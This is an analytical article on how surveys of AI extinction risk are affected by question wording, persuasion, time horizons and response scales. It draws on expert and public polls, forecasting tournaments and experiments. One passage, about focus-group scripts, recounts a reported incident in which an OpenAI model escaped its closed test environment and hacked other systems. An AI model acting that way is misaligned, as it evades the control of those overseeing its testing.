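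Dietterich's point about the assumption of human-level machines applies to only one of the four versions. The three direct extinction questions did not require that assumption, and they produced higher means. Van Erven's complaint could weaken his own position, because adding a mechanism to the question to satisfy him would probably have raised the estimates, as naming loss of control did.

Grace also concedes that the direct questions combine two outcomes. They ask about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", because the team wanted to include futures in which people survive but have lost all say over what happens. The answers therefore don't show how much probability the researchers gave to extinction alone. Some respondents named risks other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Headlines in January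 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

The team ran a further wave in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon, but the blog of AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, lists no post that reports them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 expert survey, about 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower" when asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Researchers may well have become more supportive of slowing down in those three years, but part of the increase could come from asking which policy they favour instead of which pace would make them most optimistic.

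### Persuasion

The comparisons so far mostly changed the question. Other researchers keep the question fixed and change what people read or hear before it. Both methods can produce the same gap between groups, but for different reasons. A wording effect makes people with the same beliefs report them differently, whereas persuasion changes the beliefs themselves. Persuaded people should therefore answer any sensible version of the question differently, and should still do so weeks later. YouGov's pause question mixed the two methods, because its longer versions added arguments to the question itself.

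Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, as critics often worry. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons, from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

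The extinction headlines raised fears of extinction slightly. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step while the rest did not move. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

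Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 in the first study and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. The main evidence that extinction headlines distract people from present harms comes from the second study, where people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the largest change in either direction, but it fell just short of significance after correction, and the same measure rose by 0.11 in the third study. These results do not rule out distraction.

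Ratings also let people score one fear higher without scoring another lower. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings too, which force people to put one outcome above another, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. In a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that lobby on AI policy. In those coalitions, he had seen the two camps benefit from each other's work.

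Style alone seems to matter less than content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions that make AI sound human change how people see it. They edited the same articles into two versions. In one, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, participants answered questions about AI, read one version and answered again. The final sample was 815 people, including 97 who read a separate set of articles about severe dangers from AI.

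The human-sounding language made no noticeable difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is to blame for harm and whether humans could lose control of AI. For the articles on language models and recommendation systems combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that there is no effect.

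The articles on danger did give readers a more negative view of AI's impact on society. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they had not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Readers' answers also showed less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but they answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order. If the second set was harsher, the answers would have looked like lost confidence even if opinions had not changed. The groups that read neutral articles answered the same two sets, so a comparison with them could show whether this happened. The result on loss of human control, the topic closest to extinction, was inconclusive.

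A text can make people more worried without giving them a reason to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

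This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, but it yields only relative scores. Some message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive, and the results do not show whether anyone thinks extinction likely. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can pull down the theme's average. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, and the theme's average was neutral without it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which is consistent with YouGov's poll, where a concrete cause worried people more than extinction in general. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for AI regulation and recommend campaigning on jobs and children first.

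Describing a real event may make extinction sound less abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that recorded American men's and women's reactions as they listened to scripts. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. Engagious reports no effect sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the change.

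The largest shift in stated probabilities comes from the study with the weakest design, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

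The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. Of those who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The shift was largest among people who knew little about the subject, 60% of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This may be because newcomers learned something from the event, but they may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker.

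The study had no control group, such as an audience at an unrelated lecture, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in one evening. Kestin and Soares also asked the question only that evening, so the study does not show whether the change lasted.

The audience's starting median was about 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who choose to attend a lecture with that title are probably more worried than most, but the question was also different. Kestin and Soares took their wording from the expert survey and added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 5% to the original question and 40% to the Harvard one without changing their beliefs about AI.

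## How the time horizon changes answers

A survey question's time horizon is the period within which the event is to happen. YouGov's repeated question about AI ending the human race has no time horizon, whereas the 2018 study asked about the next 50, 100 or 500 years. The horizon should affect answers a great deal, since a disaster has ten times as long to happen in 500 years as in 50, but many people's answers change less than they should.

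### What consistent answers look like

The chance of extinction cannot fall as the time horizon gets longer, because an event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Grace therefore treats the 5% that AI researchers gave for the next 100 years as a minimum for the chance of such a catastrophe ever happening.

How fast the chance should rise depends on the risk in each period. The simplest assumption is that this risk, which statisticians call the hazard, stays constant. If the chance of extinction in a period of length *t* is *p*, the chance of surviving that period is 1 − *p*. To survive for a time *T*, humanity has to get through *T*/*t* such periods in a row, so the chance of extinction by the end is

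P(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*).

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Someone who added the yearly chances would get 100%, and someone who averaged them would get 1%.

The yearly risk of a catastrophe can change over time. The risk of nuclear extinction was zero before nuclear weapons existed, and it has since varied with the size of the arsenals and relations between the countries that own them. A person who expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in 20 years could, without contradiction, give a 1% chance of extinction for the next decade and 20% for the next 50 years. Someone who thinks humanity will learn to control AI could give 10% for 50 years and 11% for 500. The formula is therefore a benchmark,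 and an answer that departs from it may be reasonable.

### The 2018 estimates

Participants in the 2018 study answered for all three horizons, in random order.

| Horizon | Median | Median if the hazard were constant | Mean | Answered 0% | Answered 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 1% (starting point) | 8% | 34% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 2.0% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 9.6% | 29% | 7% | 30% |

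The medians rose faster than they would under a constant hazard. Taken literally, they imply a 1% risk in the first half-century, about 4% in the second and about 2% in each one after that. Rounding is a simpler explanation than a belief that the coming century will be unusually dangerous, though some people do believe that. Only 5% of participants typed a number between 0 and 1 for the 50-year horizon, so most people with a small risk in mind chose a whole number. If the 50-year median had been 2% instead of 1%, a constant hazard would have given 4% and 18% for the longer horizons, close to the actual answers.

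Rounding may also explain many of the 0% answers. At least 27% of participants must have given 0% for 50 years and a higher figure for 500, although a risk of zero stays zero however long it compounds. Someone who thought the 50-year risk was 0.4% could have rounded it down to 0% and still given 4% for 500 years.

Perhaps no participant gave all three median answers. In a hypothetical survey of three people, one expects no danger for a century and answers 0% for 50 years and 20% for 500. Another assumes a constant hazard and answers 1% and 9.6%. The third, a pessimist, answers 30% and 97%. The medians are 1% and 20%, as in the 2018 study, but nobody gave both answers. The study's medians do show that some participants departed from a constant hazard. If everyone had applied the constant-hazard formula exactly, their answers would have been in the same order at every horizon, so the medians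 would have followed the formula too.

Means do not have to follow the formula even when every individual's answers do, so they can seem to show the opposite problem. An 8% chance per 50 years compounds to 57% over 500 years, but the mean answer was only 29%. If half of a group thinks there is no risk and the other half thinks there is a constant 16% risk per 50 years, the group's mean is 8% at 50 years and 41% at 500. Depending on how opinions are spread, the mean of a consistent group could start at 8% and end anywhere between 8% and 57%.

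### Likely within a decade or a millennium

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked respondents to choose a verbal category for how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. The share who thought this at least somewhat likely was 18% for 10 years and 51% for 1,000 years, so it rose less than threefold when the period was a hundred times as long.

The formula applies to each person's own probability estimate, not to these figures, which are shares of respondents. Someone who calls an event likely once its chance passes 50% should call extinction likely within a thousand years if they put the risk at a constant 0.7% per decade. Anyone with a lower estimate can consistently call it unlikely at both horizons. For example, the median answer of 1% for 50 years compounds to 18% over a thousand years. About 30% of YouGov's respondents thought humanity's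 end was unlikely or impossible within a thousand years, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

The 18% for the next decade is harder to take literally. In the 2018 study, only 6% of participants put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, even over a period five times as long. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the launch of ChatGPT came between the two surveys and may have made people more pessimistic, but most of the 18% probably meant a chance well below 50%. People may also use phrases like "somewhat likely" differently depending on the time horizon. A 5% chance of extinction is alarming for the next ten years but sounds modest for the next thousand, so a person could reasonably call it "somewhat likely" in the first case and "not very likely" in the second. If many respondents do this, verbal categories will hide part of the effect of the time horizon.

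The share who were unsure rose only from 16% for the decade to 19% for the millennium, although a millennium is much harder to predict. These respondents may have felt unable to judge the subject over any period.

Among adults under 30, 30% thought human extinction at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and older. Even with only 150 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points. The gap narrowed at longer horizons, so a survey that asked only about the next ten years would find a larger age gap than one that asked about the next thousand. We would expect this if both groups think humanity will end eventually and differ mainly about when.

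### Questions without a date

A question such as "will AI destroy humanity?" literally covers all of future time. Over that period, the probability of extinction from any cause is close to 100%, because even a small constant risk adds up. At a risk of 1% per 50 years, humanity would be more likely than not to have died out after about 3,450 years. Most respondents probably assume a much shorter period, such as the next few years, the rest of their lives or their children's lives.

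When a question gives no time period, different people will supply different ones. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old both think there is a 1% chance per decade that AI will end humanity, and both answer for the rest of their lives. The younger one, with perhaps 60 years left, should say about 6%, and the older one, with perhaps ten, should say 1%. They would appear to disagree about AI, although they only interpreted the question differently. This may partly explain why the age gap was 33 points for concern about humanity's end, which YouGov asked about without a date, but 17 points for expecting the end within a decade. Older people may also dread extinction less.

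When a question gives no date, the period that respondents assume can also change between polls. If news coverage treated dangerous AI as distant in 2023 and as imminent in 2026, respondents may have a nearer date in mind when they answer the same question. For some purposes that is a real change in opinion, but the pollster can't tell whether people now think the disaster is more likely or only expect it sooner.

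Adding a date doesn't always seem to change answers. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe from AI was, with and without a 100-year limit, and the median answer was 5% for both questions. The respondents may think that any such catastrophe would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date.

### Asking for a chance or for a year

A survey can ask how likely an event is by a given date, or when its probability will reach a given level. Grace and colleagues used both methods to ask researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers estimated the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The other half estimated the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing).

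The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings should give the same forecast. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%. To compare the groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In 2023, the average curve reached a 50% chance after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

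Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. This gave their widely quoted forecast of a 50% chance by 2047, which lies between about 2040 for one group and 2057 for the other. The combined forecast is 13 years earlier than the one from 2022. The difference between framings does not undermine this change, because even the later result is earlier than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away.

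Other surveys have used the same pair of questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked some machine learning researchers for the likelihood of human-level machine intelligence in 10, 20 and 50 years, and others how many years it would take for that likelihood to reach a given level.

The gap may arise because people start from their first answer and adjust too little. A researcher who gives a 10% chance for the first ten years might then say 20% for 20 years and 40% for 50, which puts even odds more than 50 years away. If asked instead how many years it would take to reach each probability, the same researcher might say ten years for a 10% chance and then only 18 for a 50% chance. Adjusting too little makes the forecast later in the first format and earlier in the second. If this also holds for extinction, a poll asking when the risk would reach 10% would make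 the danger seem nearer than a poll asking for the risk by 2100.

### Insensitivity to duration

Experiments on political forecasts show that some people pay little attention to the time horizon. Early in Syria's civil war, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one random group of forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk were constant over time, 40% over three months would imply 64% over six.

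Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. If the risk were constant over time, a 15% chance over three months would imply 28% over six, so their answers were nearly consistent, even though nobody in either group saw both questions. The Assad question was an extreme case in that ordinary forecasters barely raised their estimates for the longer period. On other questions they raised them more, but still by too little.

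The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted this insensitivity. He thought people would replace the hard question of how probable something is within a certain time with the easier one of whether the arguments for it outweigh those against. The regime had loyal troops and foreign allies, but its soldiers were defecting and the rebels had momentum, and these arguments are the same for three months and for six. The reasons for fearing nuclear war or AI don't change much with the date in the question either, so people who answer from whatever considerations come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman propose, may give similar answers for 2050 and 2100.

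Tetlock and colleagues found a milder effect when the same person answered for several horizons. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about countries acquiring nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. Each forecaster gave a probability for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, after a reminder that a longer period could not have a lower probability. Estimates rose by an average of 4 points from 5 to 10 years and 8 points from 10 to 25. Compounding the 5-year estimates predicted the later ones better than adding them up, but forecasters whose 5-year estimates were 10% or higher usually gave later estimates below the compounded figure. Experts on nuclear proliferation came closest to that figure, and they also predicted more accurately than the others which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

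The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with those a constant annual risk would imply, calculated from their 10-year estimates.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Constant hazard from 5% | Other forecasters | Constant hazard from 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
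| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages follow the formula closely, while the non-experts' averages rise much too slowly. Part of that slower rise may come from averaging people with different opinions, as with the means in the 2018 study. Only 11 of the 34 were experts, and the scale moved in steps of 10 points, so a forecaster who believed 4% had to choose between 0% and 10%. Still, the two groups differed by a factor of more than two at 10 years and agreed almost exactly at 100. With only the 100-year horizon, expertise would have appeared to make no difference to how people saw the risk.

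### The same people or separate groups

These results depend partly on whether the same person answers for several horizons. Someone who has just given 5% for a century will see that the figure for 500 years should be higher, and may raise it for that reason alone. The increase shows that the person knows risk accumulates over time, but not that either number reflects a prior belief. Asking a separate group about each horizon removes this cue, so it is a stricter test of whether people take the date into account. It is also closer to ordinary polling, where respondents usually see a question with one horizon or none.

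The 2018 study asked the same people about all three horizons, which probably contributed to the steep rise in its medians from 1% to 20%. Because the order was random, about a third of the 395 participants should have seen each horizon first, before they had any other answer to adjust. A stricter test would compare only those first answers to show how much of the rise came from asking each person about all three, but the published results combine all the answers.

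## How response scales change stated probabilities

Depending on the survey, people who think human extinction is very unlikely may express that belief by ticking "not at all likely", typing a percentage or filling in the X in "1 in X". In one test, the public's median answer fell by a factor of more than half a million when the response format changed.

The test came out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, held it from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates online to see how the public compared. Later they surveyed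 people from the same sample again, asking about extinction in a different way.

### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

All the figures in the table are medians for human extinction by 2100. For extinction from AI, the experts are the tournament's AI specialists.

| Group | Form of the answer | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
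| Public, first survey | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, second survey | "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median probability of extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the two medians correspond to 400 million and about 530 expected deaths.

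The lower figure, 1 in 15 million, is hard to believe as a considered estimate. If the risk stayed at that level for every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, yet the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs struck only 66 million years ago. At 5%, humanity could expect to last about 1,500 years. That is possible if modern technology is as dangerous as some experts think, but few people who type 5% can have worked this out.

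The stated risk from AI changed little relative to the risk from all causes. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Group medians do not have to add up like one person's answers, but the pattern suggests that respondents kept a rough sense of how AI compares with other dangers while their absolute estimates fell sharply.

### Why the answers fell

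Before answering the second time, respondents read ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he suspected that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and hoped that familiar events would help them.

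The answer format, the examples and the order all changed at once, and any of them could have lowered the estimates. People see percentages mainly in settings such as elections and weather forecasts, where most of the numbers lie between 5% and 95%. They hear "1 in X" about lotteries and freak accidents, where X is often in the millions. Someone who wants to give a small probability might therefore answer 2% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other.

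Odds in the form "1 in X" can also confuse people. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers may take a larger X for a larger chance and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A very worried respondent who made this mistake would type a very large X, and the researchers would record a tiny risk. As a precaution, a survey could show each answer in a second form, for example by telling anyone who types 5% that this means 1 in 20, and let respondents change their answers.

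The examples may have lowered the estimates through anchoring, in which people's numerical answers shift toward numbers they have already seen. In further work with the public, Karger's team removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only have wanted to say that the risk was as low as the list allowed. In the second case, their answers meant "very low" and were not estimates of a specific probability.

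The same thing can happen with percentages. Karger recounted how a podcast host asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and suggested about 15%. Someone looking at the ten examples would find 15% alarming.

The last difference between the two questions is their order. Respondents gave a percentage first, and being asked for the same estimate again, this time with a list of rare events, may have suggested to them that the researchers thought their first answer was too high. A group asked only the odds question would not have had this hint.

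An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning four groups of new respondents:

| Group | Examples | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Percentage |
| B | None | "1 in X" |
| C | Ten events | Percentage |
| D | Ten events | "1 in X" |

If the odds format alone lowers estimates, group B should give far lower estimates than group A. If the examples lower them, group C should also give far lower estimates than group A. The researchers would have to write group C's examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Each person would answer only once, so no earlier answer could influence the result. A few hundred people in each group would probably be enough to detect differences of several orders of magnitude. Two more groups could see a list that stops at 1 in 100, which would test how closely the answers follow the range of the examples.

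Even a clean result would not show which group gave the best estimates, because examples can improve a guess as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example raised the estimate, so a list of rare events does not necessarily lower every answer. This was only one guess, and Karger did not know whether examples would help on average.

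### Are experts less exposed?

The public's first answers were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. If they could drop by a factor of 600,000 or more, the tournament's main results might be fragile too. Nobody had tried the second method on experts or superforecasters by September 2024, when Karger gave the interview, so the question can be judged only from argument and indirect evidence.

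The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters. Many experts had thought about these risks for years and already formed opinions, and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. A percentage format also did not confine superforecasters to whole numbers, as it seems to have confined most of the public in the 2018 study. Their median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, and their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

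Even if the second method lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median for AI would drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Earlier anchors may also have influenced the experts' opinions. The tournament's background material included previous expert estimates where available, and Karger remembered an expert who based forecasts on the risks in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Reading many estimates of 5% or 10% may help to form even an expert's firm view.

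The participants' record on other questions does little to show whether their small probabilities are accurate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, but 38 questions are too few to check small probabilities. Even if each had concerned an event with a 3% chance, there would have been a 31% chance that none of the events happened, in which case a forecaster who had said 0.3% each time would have looked right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

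The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% before the tournament's discussions to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger was cautious about attributing this to persuasion, since the participants had influenced one another and news about AI had continued. Whatever the cause, the experts' median halved over four months of argument, whereas a new format and ten examples changed the public's by a factor of several hundred thousand.

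### Lists, labels and empty boxes

Medians can also differ widely between samples given the same scale. In *Social science as a lens on effective charity*, Greenberg (2017) presented surveys of Mechanical Turk workers about the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people read identical wording, and the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. *Public opinion about existential risk*, the write-up of the 2018 study, reports these figures but elsewhere gives the lower median as 0.0001%, so the difference is at least 10,000-fold.

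Chance can produce such a jump when people cluster at both ends of a range and few choose the options in between. Suppose 46% of one sample choose 0.00001% or less and almost everyone else chooses 1% or more, so the median is at least 1%. If 53% of a second sample choose 0.00001% or less, its median falls into that bottom range. With 200 people in each sample, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 10 points, so this 7-point gap may not reflect a difference in opinion. The mean varied much less across Greenberg's surveys, from 11% to 18%, because it depends mostly on the people who give high answers.

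Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2013 and gave them no way to state a probability below 1 in 100. The scale labelled that lowest answer "No chance, almost no chance" and labelled 2 in 10 "Slight possibility". These labels match those of the Juster scale, which market researchers use to ask how likely people are to buy something. Describing 1 in 100 as almost no chance is reasonable for buying a new car, but a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction is an enormous risk.

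In Randle and Eckersley's survey, someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1 in a million had to pick 1%, which is 10,000 times as high. Someone who chose by the labels and wanted to say "slight possibility" had to pick 20%, four times the 5% median that Americans typed in a 2018 study for the same 100-year horizon. Randle and Eckersley found that 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 study. The labels may account for some of the gap, but the countries and years also differed.

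An empty box for typing an answer removes the labels and the lowest option, but people still strongly prefer certain numbers. When asked about the next 50 years, 34% of participants in the 2018 study typed 0 and another 19% typed 1. For 500 years, when most people thought the risk was larger, the most common answer was 10. The sentence that participants completed ended in "percent chance", which may have encouraged whole numbers.

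This heaping makes the 1% median less stable than it looks. 39% of participants answered below 1%, and if another 12% had done so, the median would have dropped below 1%, perhaps to zero. Participants can also type impossible answers into an empty box, and the researcher discarded everyone who typed a number above 100.

Percentage questions can nevertheless give consistent medians. The typed answers for 100 years in 2018 had a median of 5%, as did the answers for 2100 in the tournament's first public survey. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) also found a US median of 5% for this century. This agreement is not strong evidence that people believe in a 1 in 20 chance, because all three surveys could share the same bias. Coleman and colleagues' participants thought the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction became the very highest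 priority, so many of them may have used 5% just to mean "small".

### Words and percentages

Verbal categories spare people from inventing a number, but the answers are hard to compare with percentages. Two surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, seem to contradict each other. In April 2023 it estimated that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI within 10 years "not at all likely". In its June survey, described in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, respondents gave percentages, and the median was about 15%.

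Much of the conflict disappears once the time horizons are taken into account. The June question was about extinction by 2100, 77 years away. Under a constant hazard, 15% over 77 years corresponds to

1 − (1 − 0.15)^(10/77) ≈ 2%

over 10 years, and to about 10% over 50 years. A person who believed in a 2% chance could sensibly tick "not at all likely". The April survey also covered a 50-year horizon, for which the share choosing "not at all likely" fell to 46%. More than half of adults therefore thought extinction within 50 years at least slightly likely, which is compatible with a typical estimate of 10%.

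The timing may have contributed too. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between the two surveys, and the June survey asked people about it. Rethink Priorities could test the effect of the scale alone by randomly giving half of one sample the verbal version and the other half the percentage version, with the same date in both.

Rethink Priorities' 15% is more than seven times the 2% from the tournament's first public survey, although both are median percentages for extinction from AI by 2100. The tournament surveyed college graduates, while Rethink Priorities' sample represented all US adults. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys, in November 2022. Either difference could have raised the later estimate, and so could the way respondents entered their numbers.

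People seem to use "likely" just as loosely about extinction from any cause within 100 years. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 34% of respondents said this was at least somewhat likely, but only 13% of participants in the 2018 study put the chance at 50% or more.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

In everyday speech, "it's fifty-fifty" often means "I have no idea". Psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that many people use 50% the same way in surveys. A survey then contains more answers of exactly 50% than its respondents' beliefs can explain, and the researcher cannot tell who meant an even chance.

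Answers of 50 that mean "I don't know" raise the mean a lot when people's real estimates are small. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think the chance of extinction is 2%, and the other 20 have no idea and type 50. The mean is 11.6%, nearly six times the real estimate, while the median is still 2%. A journalist could also report that a fifth of the public thinks extinction is at least as likely as not, although no respondent believes this.

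Some participants in the 2018 study may have answered 50% because they were unsure. The share who gave 50% or more grew with the time horizon, as we would expect if people thought the danger would accumulate. But participants were also less confident in their estimates at longer horizons, and we would expect less confident people to answer 50% more often. Counting the answers of exactly 50% at each horizon would help to separate the two explanations.

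Answer bands hide the difference between people who think the probability is near 50% and people who choose the middle because they do not know. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's median before the discussion was in the 40% to 60% band, which would include both groups. Kestin and Soares list the bands as one possible reason the audience's median was so far above the AI researchers' 5%, since the researchers could give any number.

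Survey designers can explain what the percentages mean before asking for an estimate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public, and defined 50% for respondents as meaning that an event was as likely as not, and 0% as meaning that it was certain never to occur. These definitions should discourage careless use of both numbers, but people who have no estimate still need a "don't know" option. Designers could also ask everyone who answers 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are unsure.

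Researchers can also adjust for excess answers of 50% after a survey. In 2002, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and two colleagues proposed redistributing the surplus in studies of risk. Any such correction has to assume what people who answered "fifty-fifty" would otherwise have said, and for human extinction there is little evidence to support that assumption.

### Finer choices below 1%

On a line from 0 to 100%, all probabilities below 1% fall within the first hundredth of its length. This crowding biases estimates even when people try to be accurate. Someone whose real estimate is 0.5% can err by at most half a percentage point downwards but by almost 100 points upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research on this end-of-scale effect, which leads people to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. If 90 people out of 100 answer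 0.5% and the other ten mistakenly give answers that average 20%, the mean is about 2.5%, five times what most people answered.

A "1 in X" question has no such floor, so errors can go in either direction. This does not make the format more accurate, since a respondent who mistakenly adds or drops a zero makes the stated risk ten times smaller or larger.

Health researchers have tried to give people more room to mark very low probabilities. One design has a magnifying glass drawn over the part of the scale from 0 to 1%, with that part spaced logarithmically so that 0.01% is as far from 0.1% as 0.1% is from 1%. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and colleagues compared it with two ordinary scales and a "1 in x" scale by asking 100 veterans to estimate the chances of six events.

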